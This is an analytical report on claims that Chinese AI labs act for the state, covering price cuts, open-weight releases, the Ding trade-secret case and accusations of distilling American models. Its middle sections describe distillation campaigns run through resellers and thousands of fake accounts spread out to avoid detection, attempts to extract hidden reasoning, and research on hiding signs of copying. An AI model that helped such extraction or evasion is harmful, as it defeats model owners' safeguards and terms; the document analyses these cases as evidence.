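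### Signs of a common purpose

Some analysts still see a strategy. *Invert the American Model* (2026), from the technology research firm TechInsights, describes the cuts as a "deliberate Chinese strategy" aimed at the American labs and their valuations. InsideOver's *Perché la guerra dei prezzi dell'Ia in Cina è un problema globale* relays a more careful version from The Diplomat, which holds that many Chinese start-ups hope to win by being good enough at a permanently lower cost, until rivals can no longer charge premium prices. This is probably true, but it is an ordinary business plan, similar to a budget airline's.

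Shared investors are a more concrete sign of coordination, since they could pass a plan from one lab to another. Besides Tencent and Alibaba, the venture firm HongShan is a registered investor in four of the five start-ups, according to WireScreen. But an investor who owns part of several competitors normally wants them to compete less, because when one wins a customer with a discount, another loses money. If Tencent were coordinating the labs it partly owns, we would expect higher prices in China rather than a price war that hurts its own investments.

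Official support for open models is also real, and it began well before DeepSeek caused concern. The 2017 AI plan listed open source among its basic principles, along with a leading role for the market. The Five-Year Plan of 2021 encouraged companies to publish their software code and hardware designs. The reasons in these texts are mostly domestic. When one company publishes its work, others can build on it without paying again, and they depend less on foreign software that Washington could cut off. In "AI+" the State Council added the aim of helping poorer countries, which presumably builds goodwill toward China.

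Labs that publish their models are therefore doing what the government wants. To prove that this is why they publish, an accuser would have to show that they didn't have sufficient reasons of their own.

### Why a company would give its model away

The labs' own explanations are fairly convincing. In his 2024 interview, Liang said that secrecy gives a company only a short lead and that DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its team. Engineers like to see other people use their work, so publishing it helps him hire them. He called open source more a matter of culture than of business and said that DeepSeek would not close its models. This position was easier to hold while his hedge fund was funding DeepSeek, and whether he keeps to it now that the company has outside shareholders will be a better test of his sincerity.

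After Moonshot published Kimi K2 in July 2025, Justin Wong, an engineer at the company, wrote that the first reason for releasing it openly was reputation, and that a closed K2 would have attracted far less attention. Outside programmers had also adapted the model to run on other machines within a day, which saved Moonshot the work.

Chinese labs have a further reason to make their models free to download, which American labs don't share. Many foreign companies are unwilling to send confidential data to a server in China, where intelligence agencies could demand it. If they can download the model and run it on their own machines, they don't have to send the data anywhere. This removes the most obvious objection to using a Chinese model, although the model itself could still contain a hidden flaw.

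The large platforms also earn money from cloud services, so they can treat a free model as advertising. It doesn't matter much to them whose model the customer runs. Tencent Cloud, for example, sells access to DeepSeek's V4 models as well as its own.

Chinese companies have made different choices about which models to give away, which is hard to explain if the Party ordered them all to hurt American companies by releasing their strongest ones. Two of the richest, ByteDance and Alibaba, have held back top models. ByteDance has kept its main Doubao models closed. Alibaba publishes many versions of Qwen, but in September 2025 it kept Qwen3-Max, its largest model at the time, closed. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their best models.

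The government could try to limit open releases. It has restricted travel by AI researchers and reversed the sale of Manus to keep technology in China, and open releases work against that goal because anyone abroad can download the models. The Ministry of Commerce keeps a list of technologies that companies may not export without permission, and in 2020 it added some kinds of AI. But there is no public sign that officials have used the list to stop a lab from publishing a model. In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it calls the world's largest open-source model.

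### Would an American court call it predatory?

American law distinguishes predatory prices from merely low ones with a test from the Supreme Court case *Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson* (1993). Brooke Group's company Liggett had built a business in generic cigarettes, and it accused Brown & Williamson of selling its own generics at a loss to make Liggett raise its prices. The Court required a plaintiff to prove that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs and that the seller had a realistic prospect of making up the loss later by charging more.

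Liggett lost on the second requirement, despite good evidence of hostile intent. The Court accepted that a jury could find that Brown & Williamson had sold below cost for about 18 months and had meant to harm Liggett. But it saw no realistic way for Brown & Williamson to recover its losses, since it had only about 12% of the cigarette market and would have needed its competitors to go along with higher prices.

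#### A worked example

DeepSeek has published enough information to make a rough estimate of its running costs. In March 2025 it gave figures for one day's use of V3 and R1, the models it was then selling. It used an average of 226.75 servers with eight Nvidia chips each, and assumed that it could rent a chip for $2 an hour:

226.75 × 8 × 24 × $2 = $87,072 a day

The servers handled 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens that day. They could reuse earlier work for 342 billion of the input tokens, and DeepSeek charges much less for those. The table applies the reduced V4-Pro prices to the same traffic. Engadget's *DeepSeek permanently reduces the price of its flagship V4 model* gives the highest and lowest prices, and Zhang's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* gives the middle one.

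| Type of token | Millions of tokens | Price per million | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, reused | 342,000 | $0.003625 | $1,240 |
| Input, new | 266,000 | $0.44 | $117,040 |
| Output | 168,000 | $0.87 | $146,160 |
| Total | | | $264,440 |

This is about three times $87,072, so DeepSeek would lose money on each sale only if V4-Pro cost more than about three times as much to run as the older models. A technician at another AI company told Global Times that the V4 series needs 27% of the computing of the previous generation. If so, DeepSeek is selling V4-Pro well above its running cost.

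This estimate is uncertain for several reasons. DeepSeek supplied the cost figures and had an incentive to look efficient. It also said its actual income was much lower than its list prices implied, because its app is free and it gave discounts at night. V4-Pro may run on Huawei chips with different costs. According to Digital Pakistan, DeepSeek blamed the high launch price on a shortage of computing power and expected a large drop only in the second half of 2026, so the early cut needs explaining.

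Global Times also quotes an industry insider as saying that DeepSeek's prices were close to the cost of electricity alone, which would put them far below the full cost. That seems very unlikely. If each server uses ten kilowatts and power costs ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for all the servers comes to about $5,400 a day. Perhaps the insider was thinking only of the tiny price for reused input.

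Other companies would do worse on this part of the test. Zhipu's prices were close to cost in early 2025, and Baidu went below cost in 2024 by giving models away, since running them costs money. But Baidu did this to win customers from Alibaba and ByteDance.

#### Getting the money back

An accusation of predatory pricing fails on the second requirement. If DeepSeek drove OpenAI out of business and then raised its prices tenfold, its customers could move to Moonshot, Zhipu or Google. They could also keep using DeepSeek's models through another provider, because Tencent Cloud and anyone else with enough computers can run the published weights and charge less. A company that planned to profit from a monopoly later would not publish weights that let competitors undercut it.

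A joint price war would pay off only if the whole Chinese industry later raised prices together, and it has shown little ability to do that. The US Supreme Court was sceptical of such joint schemes in *Matsushita* (1986), a case about Japanese television makers.

The test has a serious gap because it assumes that the seller wants to make money. A government might accept losses if the damage to American companies were valuable enough, as Galloway suggests. *Brooke Group* can therefore show that predatory pricing would be a bad business decision for the labs, but not that Beijing would refuse to fund it. Such funding would have to appear somewhere, for example as a subsidy for foreign sales or compensation for labs that cut their prices. The known subsidies pay for computing, and cities offer them to attract companies, regardless of where their customers are.

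### Why trade law fits badly

Trade law addresses government export subsidies, but the World Trade Organization (WTO) wrote its detailed rules on dumping and subsidies for goods such as steel and solar panels.

Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, which is usually the price at home. DeepSeek charges Chinese customers 6 yuan for a million output tokens from V4-Pro, or about 88 cents at the exchange rate Zhang used, and its dollar price is 87 cents, so by that comparison there is practically no dumping. Open-weight models are free in both countries, so there is no price difference. If the home price is itself below cost, investigators can calculate a normal value from production costs and a reasonable profit. For AI, they would have to decide how much of a lab's research spending to assign to each token, which could produce almost any result.

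The usual remedy is an extra duty, which customs officers collect when the goods arrive, but a chatbot's answers don't pass through customs. WTO members also agreed in 1998 not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, and they renewed that agreement many times. If an American company downloads a Chinese model and runs it in Virginia, it is hard to say what has been imported after the first copy.

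The WTO's agreement on subsidies covers only goods. Services have a separate agreement, GATS. Under its Article XV, members recognise that subsidies can distort trade in services and must negotiate rules about them, but they have never agreed on any. A country that thinks a subsidised service is hurting it has only a weak remedy. It can ask for consultations, and the other side must give the request "sympathetic consideration".

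Chips are different because they are goods. WTO rules prohibit subsidies that depend on using domestic products instead of imported ones, so a computing voucher valid only on Huawei hardware could be challenged. That case would be about lost sales of Nvidia chips, though, and OpenAI would get nothing from it. A government that wants to protect its AI companies from cheap Chinese models is more likely to restrict who may use them, as Wang recommends to countries worried about a repeat of what happened with electric cars.

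## Is the training of Chinese models on American ones a state operation?

The public evidence shows that Chinese companies copy American models to improve their own products, and that the Chinese government knows about it and has not visibly stopped it. The American labs and agencies that accuse these companies have not published evidence that Beijing ordered the copying. At most, they claim that the government probably knew.

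The dispute is over unauthorised distillation. The accused labs accessed the American models through resellers and many fake accounts, and spread out their requests so that the owners would not notice.

### What each accuser claimed

Anthropic published the first detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, on 23 February 2026. It accused three Chinese labs of sending more than 16 million requests to its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax sent over 13 million of the requests and Moonshot over 3.4 million. DeepSeek sent about 150,000, less than 1% of the total, although it is the lab that American politicians most often treat as an arm of the Party.

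Anthropic had fairly good evidence about who was responsible. It says it traced the DeepSeek accounts to specific researchers at the company and matched the Moonshot accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. It does not claim to have traced the activity beyond these employees. It mentions the Party only once, in a general remark that foreign labs, "including those subject to the control of the Chinese Communist Party", can use distillation to get around export controls. It doesn't say which labs it means or how the Party controls them.

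The Chinese state influenced some of the requests through its content rules. DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid these subjects. DeepSeek needed such answers because of the rules, but that isn't evidence that an official told it to ask Claude.

OpenAI made its accusation the same month, in a letter to the House committee on the CCP. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI reported evidence of "ongoing attempts by DeepSeek" to distil models from OpenAI and other American labs. In this passage OpenAI blamed only DeepSeek, although in 2025 it had said that the United States was competing with the CCP itself.

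Michael Kratsios's White House memo of 23 April, officially NSTM-4, was vaguer and named no company, according to Defense One. Kratsios conceded that the copies only appear to match American models on selected tests, ASIS International reported. The State Department soon sent a cable accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

The NSA, CISA and FBI issued their joint advisory, AA26-251A, on 8 September. They added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu to the three labs that Anthropic had accused in February, and dated the copying to late 2024. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published the same month, listed seven Chinese labs, including Xiaomi, which the agencies had not named. Alibaba's campaign was the largest. ThePrint reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July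 2026, about nine times the total for the three labs in its February report.

| Accuser and date (2026) | Who is accused | What it claims about the state | Step on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax | The Party controls some foreign labs; no example | None shown |
| OpenAI, February | DeepSeek | No claim in the published passage | None |
| White House memo, April | Unnamed entities | They are mostly based in China | None |
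| NSA, CISA and FBI, September | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun, Zhipu | The government was "likely" aware | Aware |
| Anthropic, September | Seven labs, including Alibaba and Xiaomi | The labs are based in China | None |

These accusers are not fully independent. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies wrote that MiniMax switched its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. Anthropic had reported the same detail in February, so the agencies probably drew on Anthropic's data or its report. Anthropic describes the kinds of records it used but has not published them, so outsiders cannot verify some of its claims.

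### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The NSA, CISA and FBI make two different claims about what the Chinese government knew. In their summary, they say that six named companies extracted data "likely with Chinese government awareness". In the section on attribution, they say that China's AI sector turned to distillation "likely with the knowledge of the Chinese government". Officials could easily know that the industry relies on distillation without knowing that StepFun was using it on GPT-5.

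Neither passage says which officials knew or when they found out. SecureWorld points out that the agencies present no direct evidence of state direction and only infer that the government was aware. They qualify that inference with "likely", which American intelligence agencies conventionally use for a probability of 55% to 80%, though a cyber-security advisory may not follow that convention.

By September, however, American officials had told the Chinese government about the copying in person. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times, describes meetings in Chengdu in July at which US Commerce Department officials raised the copying with Chinese regulators and warned that some of it could amount to intellectual property theft. The agencies' judgment that the government "likely" knew is therefore informative only about the period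 before those meetings, and especially before February 2026, when Anthropic made its findings public.

The Chengdu talks also provide some evidence of toleration, the next step on the scale. Beijing has kept AI engineers from travelling and undone a completed takeover, so it could presumably make a lab close its false accounts. According to an American official, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting in cases of theft, but made no concrete commitments. "Tolerates" is a reasonable description of Beijing's position since July, though it goes one step beyond what the agencies alleged and rests partly on one American official's account.

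Many news outlets went further than the agencies. The headline of Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* blamed China, although the article described the conduct of six companies. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* also blamed the country, and said that political leaders in Beijing "tacitly encouraged" the practice without directing it. Encouragement is a stronger claim than awareness, and the agencies do not allege it in either of their passages about the government's knowledge. CyberScoop also described distillation as a critical part of China's industrial policy, whereas the agencies had called it the core of the companies' own development.

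Treating the agencies' caution as a hint of state approval also stretches the claim. TechRadar's *FBI, NSA warn Chinese AI companies like DeepSeek and Alibaba* acknowledged that nobody had said the government approved the copying, but suggested that readers could infer it. If the three agencies had wanted to accuse Beijing of approving it, they could have written that it likely did. They named companies, models and dates, so it is hard to believe that politeness kept them from saying what they thought of the government.

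### One campaign or several?

Anthropic's February accusation described three campaigns and attributed each one to a single lab. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* instead reported that the three labs had worked in "a coordinated 'distillation' campaign". Like Kratsios, Anthropic used "coordinated" to describe a lab's many accounts, not the labs themselves.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so any Chinese lab that wants it has to go through a reseller. These resellers are commercial businesses with many customers, and one network mixed the labs' requests with those of unrelated clients. Labs that buy from the same kind of reseller will have similar methods even without coordinating, so the "similar playbook" that Anthropic said the three labs followed could be a sign of a shared plan but does not establish one.

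The labs also duplicated one another's work. Moonshot and MiniMax both collected Claude's answers on coding and the use of software tools. The NSA, CISA and FBI list Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 among the sources for both DeepSeek and Moonshot. Partners in a joint project could have collected each set of answers once and shared it, which would have been cheaper and created fewer suspicious accounts for the Americans to find.

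Their timing also looks independent. Anthropic found that MiniMax's requests were timed in line with its own public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to it within a day, as a lab would if it wanted the best available material for its next release.

Anthropic doesn't explicitly call the labs independent, and it could not have seen whether they exchanged data privately in China. But the behavior it did see is much more consistent with the labs competing than cooperating.

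### What the Chinese documents say

The Reuters review of Chinese documents found that Beijing encourages distillation in general, but that government documents contain no instruction for companies to distil American models. The January 2026 policy package on AI in manufacturing supports distillation along with other ways of adapting models for industrial use. Shanghai and Shenzhen have encouraged techniques that reduce the need for computing power.

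Since factories can distil free Chinese models, the policy isn't good evidence of a scheme to copy American ones. It may still have helped to normalise the practice, because a lab whose government praises distillation has little reason to think officials will object if it distils Claude.

Researchers in China have certainly chosen to train models on the output of American ones, and some have said so in print. In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University reported selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and using another OpenAI model to translate them. The team trained a version of Qwen on the resulting 10,750 examples. Researchers at Alibaba, Qwen's developer, wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese. These teams evidently did not think they were taking part in a secret operation, since they published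 their methods under their own names.

Reuters also reported that Chinese developers had in recent months asked MIIT, the industry ministry, where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection of its output begins. This claim comes from one anonymous person, and the ministry did not respond to Reuters.

A lab copying American models on a ministry's instructions would not need to ask that ministry for permission. The request makes much more sense if the labs decided to copy on their own and became worried when Washington started threatening sanctions. The ministry may have encouraged them privately, and they now wanted written approval to protect themselves, or a different part of the government may have been giving the orders, but there is no evidence for either.

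The inquiry also affects the government's responsibility from now on, because MIIT, which regulates these companies, can no longer say that it did not know. If the companies stop when MIIT tells them to, that will show how much control it had all along. If MIIT instead tells them that collecting American output is acceptable, the state will have moved from tolerating unauthorised distillation to encouraging it.

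The best evidence for a direct state role concerns a different group. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviewed dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that some researchers working on unauthorised distillation had ties to the People's Liberation Army, the defence industry or state-owned research academies. Some of the research covered ways to hide the signs of copying, and some of the distilled models were for surveillance, public security or cyber operations.

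A state academy copying an American model is the highest level of state involvement, because the government itself is doing the copying. But a "tie" can be anything from an army salary to a shared grant, so each case needs checking. Jamestown describes the purpose as giving the police and the army better tools, which is a serious matter for American security but not an attempt to ruin OpenAI. And the fact that military researchers copy models for their own use is not evidence that anyone told Moonshot or MiniMax to do it.

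### How much does distillation explain?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' AI work, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the copying. The inference is weak because the number of questions a lab asks does not show how much its model improved. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the labs' gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but that Anthropic could not measure them precisely. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), neither Anthropic nor the agencies have put a figure on distillation's role in Chinese AI as a whole.

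The agencies speak of billions of tokens, which is a small amount compared with all the text a model learns from. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, according to its technical report, so ten billion would be less than 0.1% of the total. But distillation is most useful in the last stage of training, when a lab teaches the model to reason, write code or carry out tasks. This stage needs far less data, and DeepSeek's R1 paper reports using about 800,000 examples for its main round. The 150,000 exchanges in Anthropic's February report would be almost a fifth of that number if each produced one usable example.

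Published experiments show how much distillation can improve a model. *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (Muennighoff et al., 2025) trained a medium-sized Qwen model on just 1,000 questions, with reasoning and answers from Google's Gemini. The model's score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 27% to 50%. DeepSeek's R1 paper compared distillation with the main alternative, learning by trial and error with rewards for correct answers. A Qwen model of the same size scored 47% on that competition after trial and error, and 73% after learning from R1's worked answers.

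A few good answers can therefore save a lab a lot of work. But both experiments used a student much weaker than its teacher, and a student has less to learn as it catches up. Neither experiment measures what Alibaba or Moonshot gained for their largest models. Measuring that properly would require training the same large model with and without the American data, which only the Chinese labs could do.

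Some of the dates in the agencies' examples don't fit. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One is GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025. Most of the others also came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January of that year. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later in 2025. Even so, only the older GPT-4 models on the list could have been used to train the original R1, which caused Nvidia's shares to fall.

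The claim about Moonshot raises a similar doubt. The agencies say it used a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published its safety report on Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July. Unless Moonshot had access earlier, it had about five weeks, which is enough time to improve a nearly finished model but not to build one of the largest open-weight models in the world.

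People who know the industry disagree about how important distillation is, and not simply along national lines. A Wall Street Journal explainer in the Hindustan Times reports that Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, is among those who think distillation may have helped Chinese labs earlier but is not the main reason for their recent progress. His opinion deserves extra attention because OpenAI is one of the accusers and would benefit if people believed the opposite. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several, along with advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A Moonshot executive said that K3's performance came from fundamental innovations and not from copying, but his company has a clear interest in denying that it copied.

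An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap is narrowing. An Anthropic executive estimated in July that distillation had helped to cut China's lag from 12–18 months to 6–9. Epoch AI's average for 2023 to 2025 is seven months, which is close to the second figure but much shorter than the first. Anthropic also has a policy interest in the claim, because it supports export controls on chips. It argued in its February report that rapid Chinese progress is not evidence that the controls have failed, because much of that progress came from American models.

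Distillation is most likely a valuable shortcut in the final stages of training, and calling it a "critical core" probably goes beyond what anyone has demonstrated. If the agencies are right that it is critical, the case for a state operation weakens, because a lab with so much to gain from copying would have done it without being told.

### China's reply

The Chinese government disputes the accusation itself but has not denied knowing about the distillation. On 9 September, the day after the advisory, a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the allegations groundless and without legal basis, Chen and Li reported. The ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress competition and monopolise computing power, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext for action against Chinese companies. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy,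 called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, according to The Next Web.

None of the six companies responded to requests for comment on the advisory, and the Wall Street Journal found that they had not directly denied distillation. Global Times complained that the agencies had provided no evidence. The complaint is partly fair, since a list of models does not prove that anyone copied them, but a company that had not copied them could have helped its case by saying so.

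An American case supports China's charge of a double standard better than the example the ministry gave in July. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that he had used OpenAI's output to train the models of xAI, a competitor. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to build competing models. The ministry's example was that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Most of those models are open-weight, and developers generally accept that others may distil open-weight models, so this differs from what the Chinese companies are accused of.

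Musk's admission suggests that labs copy rivals for commercial reasons, even with no government behind them, so copying by Chinese labs can't show that the Party ordered it. The admission does not excuse anyone else, and the agencies say the Chinese campaigns took place on an industrial scale.

### Is it illegal?

Distillation is legal in itself. The clearest wrong is breach of contract, because OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and Anthropic also bars Chinese companies from using Claude at all. Lawyers who advise AI companies told the Wall Street Journal that the American labs could sue on this basis and argue that the copying had cost them sales. But the lawyers saw little point in suing, because a lab would have trouble proving its case when the customer had used foreign middlemen, and the models would be several generations out of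 date by the time a court ruled.

A copyright claim looks weak. Legal specialists doubt that a model's answers count as intellectual property the way a book does, since American copyright law requires a human author. OpenAI's terms also give users whatever rights exist in the answers they receive, so OpenAI would have to sue over text it had given to the customer. And the copier trains a model on the answers rather than republishing them, while American labs have argued that training on text owned by authors and newspapers is lawful.

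Trade-secret law is more promising, but courts have not settled how it applies. A company must have taken reasonable steps to keep the information secret, and anyone with a subscription can read Claude's ordinary answers. A better candidate for a secret is the internal reasoning that the labs partly hide, which both Anthropic and the agencies say Chinese developers tried to extract. American law allows a competitor to study a product to work out how it was made, but not to obtain secrets by misrepresentation, which could include opening accounts under false names. The labs have one helpful precedent in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), where a federal appeals court accepted that a rival who used a program to collect millions of insurance quotes might have stolen a trade secret, even though anyone could look up each quote on a public website.

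These would all be claims against a company. A case against China itself would fail under international law on the present evidence, because being aware of a company's conduct is not the same as directing or controlling it, and a breach of Anthropic's terms of service does not breach China's obligations to the United States. The American complaint against Beijing is better understood as the political argument that a government which regulates these companies closely should make them stop.

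### What Washington has done

By mid-November 2026 the American response consisted mostly of warnings. In June President Trump signed national security memorandum NSPM-11, which orders agencies to protect advanced models from theft by foreign adversaries, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*. On 23 July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for Chinese firms whose copying amounted to theft. He also mentioned the Entity List, which restricts American exports to the companies on it. The September advisory gave the American labs technical advice but proposed no specific penalties.

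The main proposed law is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, the day before the White House memo. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would require the government to assess such copying, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them. The bill still has to pass both houses of Congress and get the president's signature.

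In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted in May that the U.S. government's plan would frighten any Chinese lab. Anthropic's later figures suggest he was right. The Alibaba campaign, the largest Anthropic has measured, ran from May to July, immediately after the White House memo and the State Department's cable. Alibaba either did not believe the threats or thought Claude's answers were worth the risk.

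Some American companies oppose a stronger response. In a July open letter, Nvidia, Microsoft and others warned against "sweeping restrictions" on techniques that matter for innovation, and asked the government to use targeted legal and commercial measures against unlawful distillation. Nvidia sells chips to developers of every kind, so it has little to gain from a ban. But the companies have a point, because a law that defined distillation too broadly would also restrict American developers who distil open models with permission.

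Reuters asked the Commerce Department about the issue on 17 November, two days before the end of a summit in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi were expected to meet. The department referred Reuters to earlier statements by Bessent and others, which suggests that sanctions over distillation were still only a threat. Washington had announced on 16 November that it would tighten China's access to advanced chips, a measure that affects Chinese labs whether or not they distill American models.

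The US government does not need to determine Beijing's role before it acts. Under the bill, as Just Security describes it, a lab could face sanctions for its own copying even if no Chinese official knew about it.

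## What evidence is there of espionage or sabotage against Western labs?

Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, stole AI secrets for a start-up he was founding in China, but the trial judge found too little evidence that he did it to benefit the Chinese government. The evidence of sabotage is even weaker. DeepSeek's models have serious security flaws, but the researchers who found the most suspicious one doubt that DeepSeek planted it.

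### How Ding took the files

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on the software that lets thousands of AI chips run as one supercomputer. In May 2022 he began copying passages from confidential documents into the Notes app on his work laptop. He turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account. This process removed the labels that Google's security software looked for. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The documents included design details of the TPU, the AI chip Google developed for its own data centres.

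Ding was already looking for work in China. The Wire China reported from the trial that a recruiter had put him in touch with six Chinese companies by early 2022, without much success. That June, a Beijing start-up called Rongshu offered to make him chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month. In August, its chairman asked him about Google's internal document library. Ding replied that the documents were confidential, but that a person's knowledge was no longer confidential after he left the job. In 2023, Ding founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors in Beijing that it would "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform.

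Google nearly missed the theft. Its security staff noticed a smaller batch of uploads in early December 2023, but they closed the case after Ding told them he was not looking for another job and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Investigators found the older uploads only after someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing pitch three weeks later. Ding had escaped detection for nineteen months at one of the world's richest technology companies, so other engineers may well have done the same without anyone noticing.

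### What prosecutors had to prove

The Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) charged Ding with seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secret it lists. The two crimes differ mainly in whom the thief expects to benefit.

To prove trade-secret theft under 18 U.S.C. 1832, prosecutors must show that the thief intended the secret to economically benefit someone other than its owner, and that he intended or knew that the theft would injure the owner. The person who benefits can be the thief. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison for each count.

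Economic espionage under 18 U.S.C. 1831 carries up to fifteen years in prison. The U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* section requires the thief to act "intending or knowing that the offense will benefit any foreign government", or a foreign agent or instrumentality. The Department of Justice's *1128. 18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Four* explains that a company can be an instrumentality if a foreign government substantially owns or controls it. A plan to help a state-owned Chinese firm could therefore meet this requirement.

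Neither crime requires a wish to harm the victim. A thief who knows that the theft will harm Google is guilty of trade-secret theft even if he doesn't want to harm it. A conviction under either section is therefore good evidence that secrets were stolen, but it doesn't establish sabotage.

Economic espionage doesn't require a foreign government's involvement either. Ding asked the court to dismiss those charges because no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria refused, according to Courthouse News Service's *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). He ruled that the charges depend on what the thief intends or knows, that the thief need not have handed anything over, and that the benefit could be strategic or reputational as well as economic. Ding could therefore have been guilty even if no Chinese official knew of him, so a conviction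 alone would not have placed Beijing anywhere on the scale of state responsibility.

### The documents about intent

A jury convicted Ding on all fourteen counts in January 2026, after less than three hours of deliberation. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction for economic espionage involving AI. To show that he meant to benefit the Chinese government, prosecutors relied mainly on what he wrote in late 2023:

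- On 17 November he sent colleagues a presentation for investors that cited the State Council's 2017 AI plan and the government's rules for chatbots.
- In December he applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district, which offers support to experts who come to China. He wrote that his product would help give China world-class computing infrastructure.
- A Zhisuan memo of 14 December described plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

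Ding also met potential state partners that November. He reported that an official at Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, had offered to help fund Zhisuan with 10 million yuan if Lu Qi, the founder of the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, took part. His list of prospective customers included a research institute of China Mobile.

But prosecutors had told the jury that the theft took place between May 2022 and April 2023, months before any of this. At a later hearing, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. The prosecutors answered that Ding could have had the plan from the start, and that he downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023, when he was already courting state bodies. But they had not presented that download to the jury as theft, and Chhabria did not let them rely on it afterwards.

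A US judge acquitted Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage on 20 August 2026. The judge wrote that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", in a passage quoted by MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). But he saw no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone in the government.

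The acquittal depended partly on how prosecutors presented the case, and they might have kept the conviction if they had charged the December download more clearly. The lack of a government contact behind the theft matters more here, because clearer charges would not have changed that. Ding also had trouble raising money. Three leading venture firms turned him and Rongshu down, and prosecutors said he later invented a reference from a Google vice-president to get into MiraclePlus. A state agent might have found it easier to get funds, though an intelligence service could also have left him to raise his own money as cover.

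The theft is well established. In June, Judge Chhabria upheld Ding's convictions for stealing Google's AI trade secrets, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial*, 2026). Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the secrets to anyone, and a defence expert said nobody could plausibly rebuild Google's system from them, but neither point is a defence to taking them. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

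In April 2025 the judge in Ding's case said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it over another country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. He still let the espionage charges go to trial. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that he also refused the defence's request for home confinement, calling the theft "systematic" and "brazen".

Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the Justice Department was appealing against the acquittal. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. It said MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money for a share of the company. MiraclePlus denied investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, although the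 indictment describes a signed agreement for a 7% stake. China's commerce ministry said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets. The sanctions punish a start-up and its alleged backers for benefiting from a theft, but they don't show that the Chinese government ordered it.

### Break-ins at the labs

Hackers can also steal secrets without an insider, and there is some public evidence that they have tried. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into an online forum for OpenAI's staff in early 2023 and taken details of the company's technology, but had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI's executives did not tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. Outsiders cannot check that judgment, but the reported breach gives no basis for accusing China.

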